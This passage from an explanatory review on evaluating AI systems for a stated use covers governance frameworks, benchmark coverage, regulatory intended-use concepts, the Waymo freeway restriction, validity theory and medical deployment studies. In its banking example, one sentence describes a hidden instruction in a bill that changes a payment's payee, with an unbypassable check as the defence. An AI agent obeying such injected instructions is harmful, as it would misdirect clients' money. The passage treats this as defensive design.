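Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses, so a reader can trace a final figure back to someone's original concern. *CIRCLE* also recommends recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their answers extra weight, because a trial with only enthusiasts would miss how the system affects everyone else. The cycle is slow and expensive, and *CIRCLE* acknowledges that many teams could not sustain it alone. A small benefits office could do the first stage in a few afternoons and share the trials with other offices.

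### Deriving requirements from objectives and duties

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, start from what an organisation wants and owes to others, and work out what it must have in place before an agent may act. The name stands for Agentic Intelligence-Governance, Risk, Assurance, Controls, and Evidence. The central procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an objective, an obligation or a serious risk, and state the outcome it requires.
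2. Decide what somebody must demonstrate before deployment, what the system must enforce while it runs and what records to keep.
3. Identify the technical capabilities and services this takes.
4. Give each one acceptance criteria, an owner and a place in the system.
5. Compare these requirements with what the organisation already has, and record the gaps.

In their fictional example, a bank wants an assistant that explains bills and pays them. The bank must have the client's consent for every payment. A malicious instruction hidden in a bill could change the payee, and a retry after a network failure could pay the bill twice. Before release, the bank has to show that the system rejects a payment if the payee changes after approval, and that after a timeout it checks whether the payment went through instead of paying again. While the assistant is running, a separate service that it cannot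 bypass compares each payment with the exact payee, amount and date the client approved. The records link each payment to its proposal and approval.

Cuneo and colleagues sort existing capabilities into "sufficient", "partially sufficient", "absent" and "not yet demonstrated". The bank's ordinary payment service is sufficient, but its connection to the assistant has not yet been demonstrated, and the tests for the agent don't exist. The bank therefore authorises engineering and evaluation, but not deployment. A more capable model would not change this decision, because the bank would still have to demonstrate the connection and create the tests.

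If the gaps close, the bank would write an "operating envelope" that lists permitted and prohibited actions, accounts, spending limits, required approvals, an expiry date and the conditions for escalating a case or withdrawing permission. Cuneo and colleagues summarise the envelope as a level of independence from 0, where the agent only retrieves and presents information, to 4, where it coordinates broad tasks under supervision. The banking assistant would be at level 2, with a person approving each consequential action. The organisation may choose a lower level than the technology could support. At the benefits office, one model could support both a tool that only translates and an agent that posts letters, and each would need its own envelope.

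All three methods are still proposals. Holmes and colleagues call their rail case hypothetical, *CIRCLE* illustrates its stages without running them, and Cuneo and colleagues write that nobody has validated their framework empirically. To test it, they suggest giving matched cases to teams that use it and teams that follow established practice, then having independent reviewers look for missed requirements. Until somebody runs such tests, the methods are best treated as checklists that may catch omissions. The methods also rely on documents that an office may not have. Holmes and colleagues cite reviews that found AI documentation frequently incomplete, inaccurate or out of date.

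### How well public tests cover a stated use

An office that has stated its use can look for existing test items that match it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a public search tool for this purpose. A user describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes sample test questions for it. The tool finds the items most similar to these questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and another model removes the clearly irrelevant ones.

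Small changes in the stated use greatly changed the share of search results that were relevant. When Diddee and colleagues searched for benchmark items about writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that works in Go may therefore learn very little from a good score for "programming". Relevance varied less for stories, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. A simple keyword search produced the same pattern, which suggests that the gaps are in the benchmarks rather than the search method.

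Coverage was also lower for practical tasks than for broad subjects. At least partly relevant items made up 89% of results for topics such as law, 84% for skills such as creative writing, and 56% for concrete applications such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suspect that too few suitable items exist, but detailed requests may also be harder to search for.

Even among relevant items, the best model can vary from one set to another. On questions about Hinduism, models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on text-completion items. Differences in format and scoring explain some of these reversals, so a buyer should read the items as well as count them.

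BenchBrowser, unlike the three frameworks, is a working tool that people have tried. Ten practitioners made 4,260 judgements of whether its results were relevant. They often disagreed, mostly over whether an item was fully or only partly relevant. The study did not examine whether people who use the tool choose better models. The tool may be most reliable for showing that relevant test items are missing. For example, an office that finds almost nothing about official letters in Armenian knows it will have to write its own test.

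### Approval for a stated use

Some regulators already tie their rules to a statement of use, although they differ in who writes it and what depends on it.

| Term | What it covers | Who determines it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (EU AI Act) | The use, including its specific context and conditions | The provider, through instructions, sales material and technical documents | Whether the system counts as high-risk, and so which duties apply |
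| Intended use (US Food and Drug Administration, FDA) | What a medical product is for | The FDA, judging the maker's intent from its claims and other evidence | Whether the product is a medical device, and what the maker must show |
| Context of use (FDA) | The role and scope of a model in answering one particular question | The company that submits the model's results | How much evidence the FDA expects that the model is credible |
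| Operational design domain (driverless cars) | Places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Where and when the cars may drive themselves |

Under the EU AI Act, the same model can fall into different legal classes depending on its use. Cuneo and colleagues point out that a banking assistant is not automatically high-risk, and they exclude decisions about creditworthiness from the scope of theirs. If the bank began using it to decide who gets a loan, its class could change. "Approval" is a loose word here, since the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

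The Act has been in force since August 2024 but applies in stages. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Readers can check the current dates in the consolidated version of July 27, 2026, which Cuneo and colleagues cite.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specifies which camera to use. American doctors may generally use an authorised device in other ways if they judge it right for a patient, so the stated use restricts the company's marketing more than the doctor's practice.

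"Context of use" applies to models used to produce evidence for a regulatory decision. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development gives the example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A company wants to use a model to pick out low-risk trial participants, who could then go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for a day. The FDA would consider how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. If the decision depends on the model alone, the company needs stronger evidence for the model than if doctors also use other tests. A binding regulation, last revised in 2021, defines intended use, while FDA guidance, draft or final, only sets out the agency's current thinking.

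For driverless cars, the stated setting directly limits what the operator may do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has set different limits for different companies. According to a 2025 version of the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, WeRide could test in two cities during the day, in weather no worse than light rain and at up to 50 miles per hour. Zoox could test at any hour, but only in small areas and at up to 45 miles per hour.

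California updated its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a carmaker must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must present a structured argument that the cars are safe. The DMV can also restrict a fleet by size, location, speed or weather. It requires companies to spread the miles with a safety driver throughout the intended domain. For driverless trucks, CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that some miles from elsewhere count, but only if the company drove them in a comparable domain.

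### Waymo on the freeway

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another seemed to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway police hold back the cars behind them. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard because workers and equipment are inside.

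The order applies to cars without drivers. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists. Its taxis kept running on city streets. The DMV could remove one part of the permission and leave the rest because the permission specified settings. With a permit based only on whether the cars "can drive," the DMV would have had to choose between allowing everything and stopping the whole service.

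Waymo's good overall safety record is not enough to decide whether its cars should drive on freeways. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Waymo also said that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. These statements could both be true even if the cars had a serious weakness in construction zones, because construction closures make up a tiny part of those miles, and a car that drives past workers without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury count. The ban also carries a risk, because some passengers will instead travel with human drivers, who also make mistakes.

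The approved description of the setting was broad. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits and all hours. It excludes widespread snow or ice on the road but does not mention construction zones. A minimum mileage might not expose a weakness in handling them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company drives 10,000 of its 50,000 test miles on freeways and meets one active closure every 5,000 freeway miles, or about two in total. If its cars mishandled one closure in five, they would still have a 64% chance of getting through both without trouble. Waymo has driven far more than the minimum, but the example shows why a mileage rule should also specify which situations the miles must include.

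The DMV barred the cars from all freeways, although the trouble was mainly with closures. A narrower order to stay out of construction zones would have required the cars to recognise closures, which they had just failed to do. But a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway. The same reasoning applies at the benefits office. If the translator must not handle letters containing medical evidence, the office should sort letters by template number before the model sees them, rather than rely on the model to notice medical evidence.

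Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. It stopped using freeways in May after similar incidents, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported its return in July. The DMV will lift the new restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Good evidence of that would cover many closures with different layouts, because a month without incidents may only mean that the cars encountered few closures.

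The DMV's authority is limited to California, but the technical problem may also occur in other states. Waymo voluntarily stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Closures in Phoenix or Miami may look different from those in California, but the company had reason to check whether its cars would handle them better.

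### Uses that nobody listed

One objection is that nobody can write such a statement for a general-purpose model. Its users can ask for anything, and Balayn and colleagues found that developers' reports rarely state where or when people use the models. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue in *Contextual Evaluation of AI* that testing such models in advance can reveal problems but cannot give confidence, because nobody can describe, for example, all the documents that people may want summarised. What counts as a good summary also depends on the reader. A doctor looking for chronic conditions needs different facts from one worried about drug interactions, and a dangerous omission is hard to see. Doshi-Velez and Glassman therefore want users to judge each output while they work, with help from the software, such as a second summary of what the first left out.

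This objection applies strongly to a developer who hopes to list every use of a chatbot, but less to an organisation that controls what goes into the system. The benefits office can accept forty templates and send everything else to a person. The statement of use should also cover checking at the time of use, since somebody must have the skill and the time to do it. For an open-ended assistant, the statement may consist mainly of limits: who may use it, which data it may access, which actions it may not take and which answers need a second opinion.

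A narrow statement of intended use may also help suppliers avoid blame. A supplier can write that its product is only for use with "full human verification" and then hold the clerk responsible for every mistake. In the rail example, the managers ask whether the tool will shift liability to frontline workers, and Holmes and colleagues turn this question into a construct to evaluate. An office can check whether it has enough staff to meet the supplier's condition. Reading 4,000 letters a month at five minutes each takes 333 hours, more than two full-time clerks could manage. If the office has one clerk, it cannot meet the condition from the start, and a supplier who knows the staffing should not be able to rely on that condition to avoid blame.

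The EU AI Act also limits how far providers of high-risk systems can rely on the stated intended use. They must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A supplier can easily foresee that a clerk might skim during a busy week, so it should build in a safeguard.

A broad statement is empty if no result could count against it, as with "Supports staff with correspondence." But a broad statement can still be testable. Waymo's domain covers nearly every road, and a few cars in one construction zone were enough to show that something was wrong. A broad statement that clearly defines failure needs evidence from every part of its range, and a company without that evidence should claim less.

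### When practice moves away from the plan

Use can also change gradually without anybody deciding to change it. Clerks who trust the translator may start pasting in claimants' emails, then doctors' notes. *CIRCLE* recommends continuous monitoring for such changes, with limits on how much data evaluators collect, so that monitoring does not become surveillance of individual teachers and pupils. Cuneo and colleagues instead list events that should reopen an assessment, including new data, tools, costs or powers. When the bank in their example adds a new source of bills, it repeats the checks on security, privacy and quality. It can reuse its evidence about payments if that part of the system has not changed.

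The benefits office can monitor drift with a few figures. Suppose that 1% of the texts sent to the translator in April match no template, and clerks catch 18 of 20 planted mistakes. By August, 12% match no template and clerks catch 11 of 20. The rise in unmatched texts means that people are using the system for cases nobody tested, and the drop in caught mistakes means that the clerks' check has weakened even for the approved letters.

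If the unlisted texts turn out to be short emails about appointments, the office might test the translator on them and add them to the statement. If they are doctors' notes, it should block them. To fix the weaker check, the office should give each clerk more time or fewer letters, and it should stop using the system for letters that set deadlines until the catch rate recovers.

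## Whether a test result carries over to the setting

Once the benefits office has specified its configuration and its use, it still has to decide whether somebody else's test result is evidence about that use. Educational and psychological testers have worked for decades on this problem, which they call validity.

### What validity is a property of

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret test scores and act on them, not of the test itself. In one of his examples, a test of subject knowledge has questions that are hard to read, so it underestimates what poor readers know. But the same scores may work well for an employer who wants to predict success in a job that requires both knowledge and reading.

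*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) proposes stating each inference and assumption that leads from a score to a conclusion, which Kane calls an interpretation/use argument. The validity argument is the evaluation of whether that reasoning is complete and its assumptions plausible, given the evidence for and against them. For the benefits office, the reasoning might run from the model's score on 2,000 news sentences to its accuracy on other news sentences, then to its accuracy on the office's letters, then to the mistakes that remain after the clerk's check, and finally to what claimants understand. A large and carefully scored benchmark supports the step to other news sentences but gives no evidence about which mistakes the clerk will catch.

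Some testing experts think the word "validity" now covers too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), argues that people use it for two incompatible concerns: how well the evidence supports an interpretation of the scores, and how well it supports using the test for some purpose. An office that wants to act on a score needs both kinds of support, whether or not it calls them both validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane in putting both into one argument but treat them as separate steps, since a decision can be bad even when the interpretation behind it is sound.

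### How validity entered AI evaluation

AI researchers had borrowed parts of validity theory earlier, but in 2025 several groups used it to examine benchmarks systematically. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) starts from the claim somebody wants to make. The claim may be about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain algebra textbook, or about a construct, which they can only measure indirectly, such as mathematical reasoning.

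Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A good score is fairly direct evidence that a model can answer more questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer graduate-level questions in other formats, and much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason. To support the claim about reasoning, researchers would have to show, among other things, that the score reflects reasoning rather than memorised facts.

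Predicting performance sometimes requires less theory. If scores on Olympiad mathematics problems reliably predicted accuracy on the algebra textbook, a publisher could rely on them even if nobody agreed on what "mathematical reasoning" means. Salaudeen and colleagues add that the same claim and evidence can justify deployment in one context but not in another, because mistakes do more harm in a hospital than in a puzzle game.

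Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Their procedure is to state the inference, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

ImageNet is a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. When researchers built a new set of test photographs by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse than before, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up well on several other sets of images. A higher ImageNet score was therefore good evidence that one model would recognise images better than another, but the score was a poor estimate of how often either would be right on new photographs.

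Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark creators support their claims. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, used a language model to screen out irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
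| A contested definition, among those with a definition | 47.8% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Test items chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |

Test questions chosen because they are easy to obtain can give misleading results, and adding more questions from the same source won't fix this. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on these questions doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

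The counts describe academic benchmarks, since the review left out those that companies released without peer review. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). These limits make the exact percentages uncertain. Still, only about half of the papers offered any evidence of validity, so a buyer shouldn't assume that someone has checked what a benchmark measures.

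### Rival generalisations from one score

The case for deploying a system usually combines several conclusions that different people reached for different reasons. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that each conclusion may be well supported while the whole case is not. The paper examines projections, which are inferences from observed cases to specified unobserved ones. A projection is warranted when the evidence for it is good enough for how people will use it.

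Even a single projection involves a choice, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with a riddle about emeralds. Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain date is green. That seems to support predicting that the next one will be green too. Now call a thing "grue" if somebody examined it before that date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis predicts that the next emerald will be blue.

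Different descriptions of what a model can do may fit its test score equally well, and it can be hard to choose between them. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of legal questions correctly, and each question comes with the texts needed to answer it. The model may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions about texts it has been given, or only at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions lead to different predictions about how well the model would handle a request to search for current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations. Testing it on a few such requests might help someone choose between the descriptions, but another thousand questions of the original kind would not.

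Goodman argued that people should prefer terms with a good record in past predictions. "Legal reasoning" has such a record for people, since someone who can reason about a statute in an exam can usually learn to look one up. That record supports predictions about models much less, because their abilities may not occur together in the same way. Reynolds asks only that evaluators say how they are extending a result so that others can test the extension, and doesn't depend on any single rule for choosing between descriptions.

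### Studies that never meet

Two projections can form a chain only if one begins where the other ends. To check this, Reynolds describes each end with five fields. The table compares a legal benchmark with a law firm's intended use.

| Field | Benchmark | Firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A particular version of a model | The model with a searchable database, prompts and a procedure for lawyers' review |
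| Population | New questions written from specified templates | Two kinds of research request, admitted by a written rule |
| Conditions | The testers' prompt, settings, tools and scoring method | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Whether each answer is correct | Whether a serious defect remains in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns could be labeled "legal tasks", but they differ in every row. Where the end of one projection differs from the start of the next, someone has to supply separate evidence that covers the difference. Even when both outcomes are percentages, a benchmark score that is ten points higher need not mean that the share of defective memos is ten points lower.

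Reynolds gives an example of two true findings that can't be combined because they concern different errors. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers who follow a written procedure catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Someone might multiply the 10% error rate by the 1% of invented citations that lawyers miss, and wrongly expect one bad memo in 1,000.

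But suppose the application's search fails to find a decisive court case for 20% of requests. Nothing in the draft reveals the omission, and the procedure doesn't tell lawyers to look for missing cases. One memo in five then has a serious defect, yet both findings remain true because the benchmark involved no searching and the review study counted only invented citations. The firm could have lawyers independently list the necessary cases, and it could score drafts for omissions as well as inventions. It could also require reviewers to search for missing cases.

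Reynolds gives a similar example from practice, in which companies advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Outside researchers had not yet measured how often the tools made errors.

### Studies that meet and still mislead

Even when all five fields match, the combined conclusion may be unjustified, so Reynolds adds two requirements. The assumptions behind each inference must be compatible, including any about effect modifiers, which are variables that change the size of an effect. Evaluators must also carry uncertainty through to the final conclusion and account there for any overlap in the evidence.

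Uncertainty can grow quickly along a chain of steps. Suppose that between 10% and 20% of drafts are defective, and reviewers miss between 5% and 15% of the defects. The midpoints give a final defect rate of 1.5%, but the true rate could be from 0.5% to 3%. People can also easily miss overlap when they count studies or outputs. For example, twenty drafts from one version of a model are evidence about only that version.

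Effect modifiers are harder to spot. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (defective or not) and Z the state of the final memo after review. For requests and systems drawn from one target population:

P(Z | B) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

To predict final memos from a benchmark score, an evaluator considers each possible state of the draft. For each state, the evaluator multiplies the probability that a system with that score produces such a draft by the probability that such a draft from such a system leads to the final outcome. The evaluator then adds the products.

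A study of drafts can supply P(D | B). The formula also requires P(Z | D, B), but a study of review usually supplies P(Z | D), which averages over the systems that wrote the drafts. People usually use this average anyway. That is safe if Z and B are conditionally independent given D, meaning that once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score gives no further information about how the review will turn out. Otherwise, using the average gives the right answer only if the errors happen to cancel out.

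Reynolds describes how the assumption can fail. High-scoring systems may err mostly by omitting a case, which reviewers seldom notice, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch. The hypothetical figures below show how much this can matter, assuming that review introduces no new defects.

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
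| Defective drafts | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 54 | 396 | 450 |
| Defects left in final memos | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Defects left according to the shortcut | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The system with the higher score leaves more than eleven times as many defects after review as the other, even though it produces fewer defective drafts and reviewers catch 90% of defects overall. A firm that multiplied each system's defect rate by the overall share of defects reviewers miss would expect the high-scoring system to leave a quarter as many as the other. This error doesn't come from a mismatch between the studies, because both results come from the same systems and requests.

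Reynolds accepts that "defect" was too coarse an outcome, and that recording omissions and inventions separately would have exposed the problem as an ordinary mismatch. Reynolds also regards this split as a good way to repair the argument. But comparing the original records field by field would not have prompted anyone to make it. Somebody had to know enough about legal work to suspect that reviewers catch the two kinds of mistake at different rates.

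### Composition, convergence and replacement

A supplier may describe its evidence as "benchmark results plus local validation". Reynolds distinguishes three relations between studies that such a phrase could cover.

Composition means using one study's conclusion as a premise of the next. For example, one study might find that benchmark scores predict defective drafts across many systems, and another that defective drafts predict defective final memos under a certain review procedure. If both findings meet the requirements above, together they may support predicting defective final memos from benchmark scores under that procedure.

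In convergence, several studies support the same claim without forming a chain. A benchmark, experts' judgements and an experiment on a model's inner workings might all suggest that the model can reason. Together they can strengthen that claim without supporting a prediction about use. Reynolds cites work by Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models questionnaires designed to measure sexism, racism and moral attitudes in people. The scores were related much as psychological theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But the models' ranking by score didn't match their ranking by behaviour in corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

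Evidence from the setting itself can replace a general claim about what the model can do. If the benefits office tests the model on 500 of its own letters, with its own clerk checking the translations, it can estimate how many mistakes remain without knowing whether the model is good at translation in general.

Reynolds suggests recognising replacement by asking whether the conclusion would still have support if the earlier study had never taken place. The office's conclusion about its letters would still have support, so it doesn't depend on the benchmark.

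### An employment-law firm tests an assistant

Reynolds applies the full audit to an imaginary group of employment lawyers in Ontario. Reynolds invented the results to illustrate the method, so they are not evidence about any real product.

A developer reports that its model scores high on legal reasoning questions that come with the relevant texts. The firm is considering an application that uses this model to search the firm's legal database and draft one-page memos. Each request would ask either whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer would check every memo line by line.

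The firm tests the whole workflow as follows:

1. It develops its prompts and scoring rules on older files, then freezes the configuration.
2. It takes 200 later requests of each kind, with no more than one from any client file.
3. Before anyone sees the application's answers, two lawyers independently list the legal authorities, such as court decisions, that each memo must cite.
4. The application drafts one memo from its ordinary search results. It drafts another after the testers have put similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the results.
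5. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and blind scorers grade each memo before and after review.

A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a source, if a cited passage doesn't support the statement attached to it, or if the memo omits a required authority. The firm tolerates defects in at most 3% of final memos, and it has to justify that limit by the harm defects would do.

A type of request passes if its upper confidence bound is below 3% and every citation leads to a source. It fails if its lower bound is above 3% or if even one citation still doesn't lead to a source. Any other result is unresolved. Both bounds are one-sided at 95%, to allow for chance variation in a sample of 200.

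| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Relevant bound | Citations that lead nowhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper, 2.35% | 0 | Passes |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper, 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower, 5.90% | 2 | Fails |
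| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower, 8.41% | 3 | Fails |

The firm can't yet rule out a defect rate above the 3% limit. It found two defects in 200 memos, a rate of 1%, but if the true rate were 3.11%, a sample of 200 would still contain two or fewer defects about one time in twenty. The firm can reduce this uncertainty by collecting more memos of this kind, but not by adding the ordinary memos, because they don't test how the workflow handles irrelevant cases.

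The defect rates for the two kinds of request were much closer in the drafts than in the final memos. On ordinary search results, 19% of termination-clause drafts and 26% of reasonable-notice drafts were defective. Review cut the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses but by only 65% for reasonable notice. A firm that had tested the drafts and assumed that review corrects the same share of defective memos throughout employment law would have missed most of the difference between the final memos.

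The firm would also have missed this if it had combined the two kinds of request. On ordinary search results, it would have found 19 defective memos in 400, or nearly 5%, and rejected both uses, even though one works. If most of its requests had been about termination clauses, the combined figure might have led it to approve both.

The passing result covers termination-clause requests that meet the firm's written rule, with the same configuration and review as in the test. It doesn't cover memos that nobody reviews, work at another office or a later version of the model. Even for the requests it covers, the firm can't decide from the result alone, because it also has to compare the costs and benefits of deployment with those of other policies.

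The application's success with termination clauses and failure with reasonable notice also neither confirm nor refute the developer's general claim that the model is good at legal reasoning. All 400 requests went through an application built on one model with one benchmark score, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. To find out whether the benchmark predicts defects, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher scores made fewer mistakes. It doesn't need to do this for its own decision, because it has measured the outcome it cares about.

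### Is the audit new, and is it worth the cost?

One objection is that Kane's approach already covers all of this. If an interpretation/use argument must be complete and its assumptions plausible, it must include the assumptions that connect one study to the next. Reynolds accepts this and doesn't claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory.

Reynolds replies that Kane's advice to look for the weakest link assumes that the links form a chain. When one testing organisation designs an exam and sets out what its scores mean, somebody is responsible for the whole argument. With AI, a developer tests the model, a supplier tests an application, a customer tests the work of its staff, and a manager then combines the results, perhaps without anyone having checked whether the studies connect.

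This is a fair defence of the audit as a practical tool, but it is still an open question whether the audit is a good tool. Reynolds suggests comparing the decisions evaluators make with and without it. Until somebody does this, the case for the audit rests on examples and reasoning. The audit also depends on people to think of the differences that matter. An evaluator can fill in every field correctly and never suspect, for example, that reviewers overlook omissions.

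A more practical objection is that testing like the law firm's costs too much. If each lawyer takes half an hour to list the authorities for a request, 400 requests take 400 hours of lawyers' time before anyone reads a memo. Even then, the test may be inconclusive. Under the firm's rule, a sample of 200 passes only if it has no more than one defective memo. A workflow with a true defect rate of 1%, well within the limit, would pass only about 40% of the time. Testing 400 requests of each kind would raise that to about 89% but cost twice as much.

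Reynolds answers that a broad permission is expensive to support because it involves a large claim, and that a firm with less money can make a smaller one. The firm could check the application against a modest number of closed files, run it alongside ordinary work without sending out its memos, and keep a log of incidents. This would support a narrower, conditional permission that lists rare failures and omitted authorities as unresolved. After an update, the firm can often reuse its rules for selecting requests and scoring memos.

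The expense also depends on how hard it is to recognise a correct result. At five minutes a letter, the benefits office's clerk could check 400 translations in about 33 hours, without anyone researching the right answers first. The law firm's costs are higher because its lawyers have to do much of the legal research themselves before they can tell whether a memo has left something out.

If smaller claims are allowed, evaluators may be tempted to keep narrowing a claim until it passes. After seeing its results, the firm might search the reasonable-notice requests for a group without defects, such as requests from employees with under two years' service, and approve the application for that group. But a small group could easily have no defects by luck. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to record their claims and fallback options before they look at the results. A group found afterwards can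 still be worth pursuing, but the firm should test it on new requests.

### What general capability evidence is still good for

Benchmarks can still be useful alongside local testing. The benefits office can't try every model on the market on its own letters, so it needs to choose a few, and Reynolds suggests that benchmarks may help with this screening. The office can shortlist a model because it is more likely than others to do well, even if nobody knows how many mistakes it will make.

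Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) that found this pattern across 591 models and 12 tests. The pattern may be weakening. In Krakauer's (2026) preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A general score may therefore predict a particular ability less well than it used to, which is a reason to prefer benchmarks close to the intended task.

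An office that uses benchmarks in this way should shortlist several systems and test each one with the people who will check its output. In the invented example of the two legal AI systems, the one with the lower score left far fewer defects after review, and a firm that tested only the top scorer would have missed this.

General tests can also help a local tester decide what to test first, provided developers publish more than an average. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose figures Reynolds reports, added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared models' scores with and without it. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point. Scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. If a translation model lost points only on sentences containing dates,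 the benefits office would want to test letters with deadlines first, but it could not see that pattern from the average alone.

Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep results for individual questions, along with the exact prompts, tools and model version, and to let auditors see the data if they can't publish it. Customers hold other necessary evidence, such as which requests they receive and which mistakes get past review, so neither side can check every step from test result to deployment decision alone.

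With enough shared evidence, general scores could become useful for more than making a shortlist. Suppose thirty benefits offices test a variety of systems on the same sample of letters and publish the results. They could then see whether, and how closely, scores on a public translation benchmark predict mistakes in benefits letters. If the scores do predict mistakes, another office with similar letters could use a new system's score to estimate how many it would make, though the office would still have to find out how many its clerk catches.

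## What happened when capable systems were put to use

Reynolds invented the law firm's results, but researchers have measured how real systems perform on tests and in use. Many of the most careful studies are about medicine, where models score highly on exams and mistakes can do serious harm.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested whether a model's medical knowledge helps people who have little of their own. They asked 1,298 members of the public to read descriptions of imaginary patients, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

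| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The models had the necessary knowledge, but participants often left out important symptoms, and they often didn't put the right condition in their answer even when it appeared in the chatbot's reply. The Oxford team also had a language model play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people, but these conversations didn't predict how real people would fail.

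The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully. The models date from 2024, and a newer one may ask better questions. A higher exam score would be poor evidence that it does, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition nearly 95% of the time when they worked alone.

### A tool fitted to the clinic

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave GPT-4o to its clinicians instead of patients. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see patients without a doctor present. The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. When a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis, it sends the notes to the model with a summary of the relevant guidelines. A green tick means no problem was found, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up makes the clinician acknowledge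 a serious problem before going on.

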